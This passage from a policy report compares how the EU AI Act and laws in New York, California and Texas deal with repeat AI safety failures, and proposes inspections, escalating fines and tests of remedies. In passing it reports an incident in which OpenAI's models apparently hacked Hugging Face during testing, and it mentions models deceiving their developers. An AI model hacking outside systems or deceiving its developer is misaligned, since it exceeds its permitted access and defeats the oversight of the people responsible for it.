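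This omission looks odd next to the rules for the EU's own agencies. Under Article 100, the official who fines them must consider "any similar previous infringements", although the maximum fine is only €1.5 million. The Commission could probably still treat a company's second breach as more serious than its first, but the company could argue in court that lawmakers left out past breaches on purpose.

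The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), deal with repeat failures more directly:

- The Commission can reopen a closed case if the measures it requested turn out not to work, or if the company breaks a commitment that the Commission made binding.
- It normally has five years to impose a fine, but for repeated conduct the five years start only when the conduct stops. A company that commits the same breach every year from 2027 to 2032 could still face a fine for the first one in 2036.
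- In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before it opens a case.

The Commission can also demand as much access to a model as the company's own employees have, and can make the company switch off any logging that would record the testers' activity. Unlogged testing would be especially useful after a sanction, because the company couldn't see the tests and tailor its model to them.

Enforcement has only just begun. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 1 the Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies had received them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

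*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, among other questions, how they had changed their safety practices after recent incidents. That is the right question to ask about repeat failures, but the answers will be the companies' own accounts. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these powers yet.

Some repeat failures may fall outside the EU AI Act. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it is unclear whether it can be enforced over the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, according to press coverage summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. If the Commission can't treat that incident as a breach, it can't treat a later one as a repeat violation.

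### Other AI systems in the EU

National authorities enforce most of the EU AI Act's rules on AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. The Act's ten factors for setting fines do not explicitly include a company's past violations, although authorities could consider them under "any other aggravating or mitigating factor". Two of the factors concern fines that other authorities have already imposed, but only for the same infringement or the same conduct, so they mainly protect a company from being fined twice for one failure.

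In July 2026 the EU gave the AI Office direct control over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Under Article 75c, a company that breaks a binding commitment can face a fine of up to 3% of turnover, plus daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it complies. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum daily payment is about €2.7 million.

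These daily payments resemble the French penalty that preceded Google's change to its cookie banners. Article 101 also refers to such payments for general-purpose models, but it gives the Commission power only to impose fines. The same company could therefore face a daily penalty over its chatbot but not over the model it runs on. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), a second set of procedural rules, covering the AI Office's new powers, was still a draft in October and was planned to be adopted by the end of the year.

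The July amendments also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's regulator AKOS, and carries fines of up to 7% of turnover. It covers general image generators too, if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider must also correct misuse that people observe or report, including ways around its safeguards. A provider that blocks such images once and lets them come back could therefore break the rule even if its first fix was sincere, which would have been useful in the Grok case.

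Deployers such as lenders and employers face a longer wait. According to the same regulation, late technical standards made compliance harder than expected, and lawmakers delayed the main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants, to December 2, 2027. Until then, nobody can commit a first or repeat violation of those duties, though older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

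### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under Section 1427, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the law if it fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious incident, or breaks its own safety framework.

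Lawmakers originally set these maximums at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, which would have eliminated the higher penalty for repeats, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

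The previous section described a developer that gains $400 million by skipping a safety check. Even if New York caught every violation and imposed the maximum penalty each time, the developer would have to commit 134 violations before the penalties equaled that gain.

The law also doesn't define a "subsequent" violation. A late incident report in 2027 and a misleading statement in 2035 could count as a first and second offense, even though they are unrelated. If the attorney general sues over five unreported incidents at once, it is unclear whether four of them would count as subsequent.

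The text of the bill, A. 9449, contains several other provisions that affect repeat failures:

- A developer can weaken its own framework, provided that it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore avoid breaking a promise twice by deleting the promise.
- A reportable "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury, enormous damage, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Most of the 19 cases that OpenAI had published by October would probably not qualify.
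- Incident reports are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymized totals. Outsiders won't be able to tell whether ten incidents happened at ten developers or at one.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and has nearly the same structure. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, regardless of how many times the developer has violated the law before. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

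### Cure periods in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Before suing, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix the violation. The company avoids a lawsuit if it fixes the violation in that time and states in writing, with supporting documents, that it has done so and has changed its internal policies to prevent another.

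The law doesn't limit the chance to cure a violation to first offenders, so a company could violate the law, cure the violation and violate the law again without paying a penalty or acquiring a record. The penalty for breaking the written statement is $10,000 to $12,000 per violation, the same as for failing to fix a curable violation.

A lenient first step can make sense, as in the faulty valve example, but only if a company that does nothing then faces a large fine. Texas has the lenient first step but no harsher second one, except for companies that hold a state license. The licensing agency can suspend or revoke such a company's license if a court finds the company liable and the attorney general recommends it.

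### A federal bill with daily penalties

The US has no federal AI law of this kind. On September 24, 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026).

A year-long violation would cost up to $91 million, but a two-week violation would cost only $3.5 million. A daily penalty of this size therefore works better against companies that leave a problem unfixed than against companies that keep committing short violations.

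### The laws compared

The table leaves out the Senate bill, which isn't law.

| Feature | EU, general-purpose models | EU, AI systems | New York, from 2027 | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection power | Access to the model, including its weights and code | For systems under the AI Office, entry to premises and outside auditors | Relies on filings and incident reports | Relies on filings and incident reports | Attorney general can demand information |
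| Higher penalty for a repeat | Not a listed factor | Not a listed factor, but possible | Maximum rises from $1 million to $3 million | No | No |
| Fine relative to size | Up to 3% of turnover | Up to 3%, or 7% for banned practices | Fixed maximum | Fixed maximum | Fixed maximum |
| Checking that the remedy works | Commission can reopen the case | For systems under the AI Office, company must describe its remedy | Not specified | Not specified | Company must document its remedy |
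| Power to restrict the product | Restrict, withdraw or recall | Restrict, withdraw or recall | No operating without a current filing | No | Court order |
| Shared record | Commission informs the AI Board of fines "as appropriate" | Countries report fines to the Commission every year | State may share reports with other governments | State may share reports with other governments | None |

The evidence for some of these features is much stronger than for others.

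### Inspections

Inspections have the best evidence of any measure in the fields covered here. They cut serious injuries by about 9% when OSHA chose workplaces by lottery. AI regulators should therefore inspect companies they have sanctioned, repeatedly and without warning, and plant known flaws to see whether the companies' own reviewers catch them. The evidence is strong for workplaces but only suggestive for AI, where inspectors have no equivalent of an unguarded machine to look for.

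New York and California mostly depend on what developers choose to tell them. The EU has enforcement powers but may not have enough staff to use them. Forty of the 140 staff in the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

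A small office can still run useful inspections if it chooses companies at random. If the AI Office inspected ten of 30 model providers each year, each provider would have a one in three chance of being inspected in any year and an 87% chance of being inspected at least once in five years.

Funding is also less of a problem than it first appears, because Article 75a lets the AI Office charge its supervision costs to companies that break the rules. New York charges every large developer a share of its office's costs, which is probably the better model because the office's budget doesn't depend on finding violations.

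### A larger second penalty

The evidence for escalation is fairly good, both from air pollution control and from Queensland's penalty points.

The EU could close most of its gap without a new law. The Commission could list a similar earlier infringement as an aggravating factor in its penalty guidelines and borrow the data protection authorities' test, which also covers different breaches committed "in the same manner". New York should define a subsequent violation similarly, with a time limit.

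The second penalty should be clearly larger than the first, but later ones don't need to keep multiplying in size, because doubling fines for the worst polluters cut damage only slightly in the air pollution model.

Heavier penalties for repeat offenders could make companies hide failures or avoid harmless uses of AI. A regulator can limit this by leaving a failure off a company's record if the company reported it promptly and fixed it, unless the same control was missing in its previous failure. The AI Act already allows a smaller fine when a company reports its own infringement, but New York's maximum penalty is the same whether a company discloses a failure or conceals it.

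### Fines and company size

The evidence on the size of fines is weaker and mixed. At paper mills, whether the regulator issued a fine mattered far more than how large it was. But a leading AI developer might gain hundreds of millions of dollars by launching early, much more than a mill gains by cleaning its wastewater two weeks late. Company size is only a rough measure of the gain from launching early.

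A percentage maximum is still better than a fixed one because it allows a fine large enough to exceed the gain from the violation. New York and California should adopt one for their largest developers. The Clearview AI case shows that a percentage maximum won't help against a company that can refuse to pay.

Small firms can fairly object to fines designed for large companies. In the Pennsylvania workplace study, inspections with penalties had no detectable effect on the smallest employers, and Watson found that large fines per worker were followed by more plant closures.

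The AI Act largely meets this complaint for AI systems, because the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized company is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. A start-up with €2 million in turnover faces at most €60,000 for most breaches instead of €15 million. Article 101 has no such rule for general-purpose models, so the same start-up could in theory be fined 7.5 times its turnover. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, but a lower maximum would be more reassuring.

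### Testing the remedy

The evidence on this feature is weak because most of it comes from individual cases, but the cases are fairly consistent. Meta met its numerical targets for housing ads when an outside reviewer checked them. Facebook's first privacy order, which mostly required a program and assessments, didn't stop the problem with outside developers.

Every settlement or order over AI should therefore end with a test of the result, run by someone the company didn't choose. Regulators should repeat the test for several years, because the deterrent effect of fining paper mills fell by more than half by the second year.

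The EU comes closest, since the Commission can reopen a case when measures turn out to be ineffective, but someone has to notice the problem first. Uuk describes an open letter whose signatories argue that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

A test of results could also make developers too cautious, or be impossible to pass if it required a model that never misbehaves. The test should cover things a company can control, such as whether its monitoring catches a planted attack and how quickly it reports one.

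### Restricting the product

Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. After the summer's incidents, a spokesman publicly reminded companies that the Commission could use this power "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Companies seem to act quickly when they risk losing a market. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month of Italy's order, and X agreed within days to stop using some Europeans' posts to train Grok. This evidence is weak because it comes from a few companies facing specific, affordable demands. The theoretical argument is stronger. If a two-week head start is worth $400 million, two weeks of the EU's daily penalty would cost about a tenth of that, while keeping the model off the market would remove the head start.

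A recall also punishes customers. If a hospital runs its patient records on a model, nobody will want to switch the model off over a late report. The company knows this, so the threat of a recall won't deter it from reporting late.

Smaller restrictions are more credible. A regulator could block one feature, new customers or the next release until the company passes a specific test. It should reserve these restrictions for companies that have failed again or left a problem unfixed, and publish the exit conditions at the start, as the EPA does for its high-priority violators.

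### A shared record

A regulator can't treat a failure as a repeat if it doesn't know about the first one. OSHA can miss violations in states that run their own safety programs, and federal sentencing guidelines don't count earlier deferred prosecution agreements. These examples are good evidence that gaps in the record hide repeat failures. There is much less evidence that closing the gaps prevents repeat failures, though closing them is cheap.

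The EU already collects data on national fines every year and could publish it with the companies' names. The published data should also include settlements, cured violations, withdrawn orders and the names of parent companies.

New York may be able to start collecting companies' enforcement records without new legislation. Large developers must file a statement with the state before operating a frontier model there, and renew it at least every two years. The statement must list all their business names and major owners, which makes it harder to escape a record by changing names. The state office decides what else the statement must contain, so it could presumably ask for every enforcement action against the company in any country.

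States could also share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, as Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*.

Federal policy may interfere with state AI laws. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that a proposed FTC policy statement warns companies they risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. A company could therefore end up with a violation on its record because it obeyed a different regulator.

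The conflict is smaller for the features recommended here because the FTC's warning is about what a model tells people, while the New York and California laws are mainly about documents, incident reports and whether companies keep their own promises. New York's law also lets the state accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule instead of its own. A record should still note when two authorities disagreed about what the company had to do.

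### Supervision before launch

A regulator can also try to prevent the first failure by advising a company before it launches a product. Ireland's data protection authority, which oversees many of the largest technology companies in the EU, describes doing this from 2021 to 2025 in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). Companies voluntarily present planned products, and staff recommend changes before the products process anyone's data. The authority calls this a "quasi-regulatory sandbox" and keeps it separate from formal inquiries. It says AI cases have increased significantly, partly because of generative AI.

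Talks like these have changed some products. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish authority said it hadn't received enough information about privacy, then launched it with changes a month later. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Meta went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices and an easier way to object.

Supervision has some advantages over sanctions. It can fix a flaw before anyone is harmed, it gives companies less reason to hide problems, and it may give small companies advice they couldn't afford to buy. It also resembles a workplace inspection, where part of the benefit probably comes from an expert pointing out a hazard.

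The evidence that talks with the authority prevent failures is still weak. Companies that volunteer may already be more careful, and nobody knows what their products would have looked like without the talks. The authority is also judging its own work. Talks are not always enough, since the same authority had to go to the High Court over X's training of Grok.

Supervision may also depend on the sanctions it is supposed to replace. By the end of 2024, the Irish authority had fined Meta's companies about €2.85 billion, which gave Meta a good reason to listen. A new AI regulator that has never fined anyone might achieve much less through the same kind of supervision.

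Advice leaves no formal finding, so a company that ignores it can still count as a first offender later. Regulators should put their main recommendations in writing and treat a failure they had warned about as more serious than one that nobody foresaw. They should also have staff who did not give the advice decide penalties, because an official who helped shape a product may not want to admit that it broke the law.
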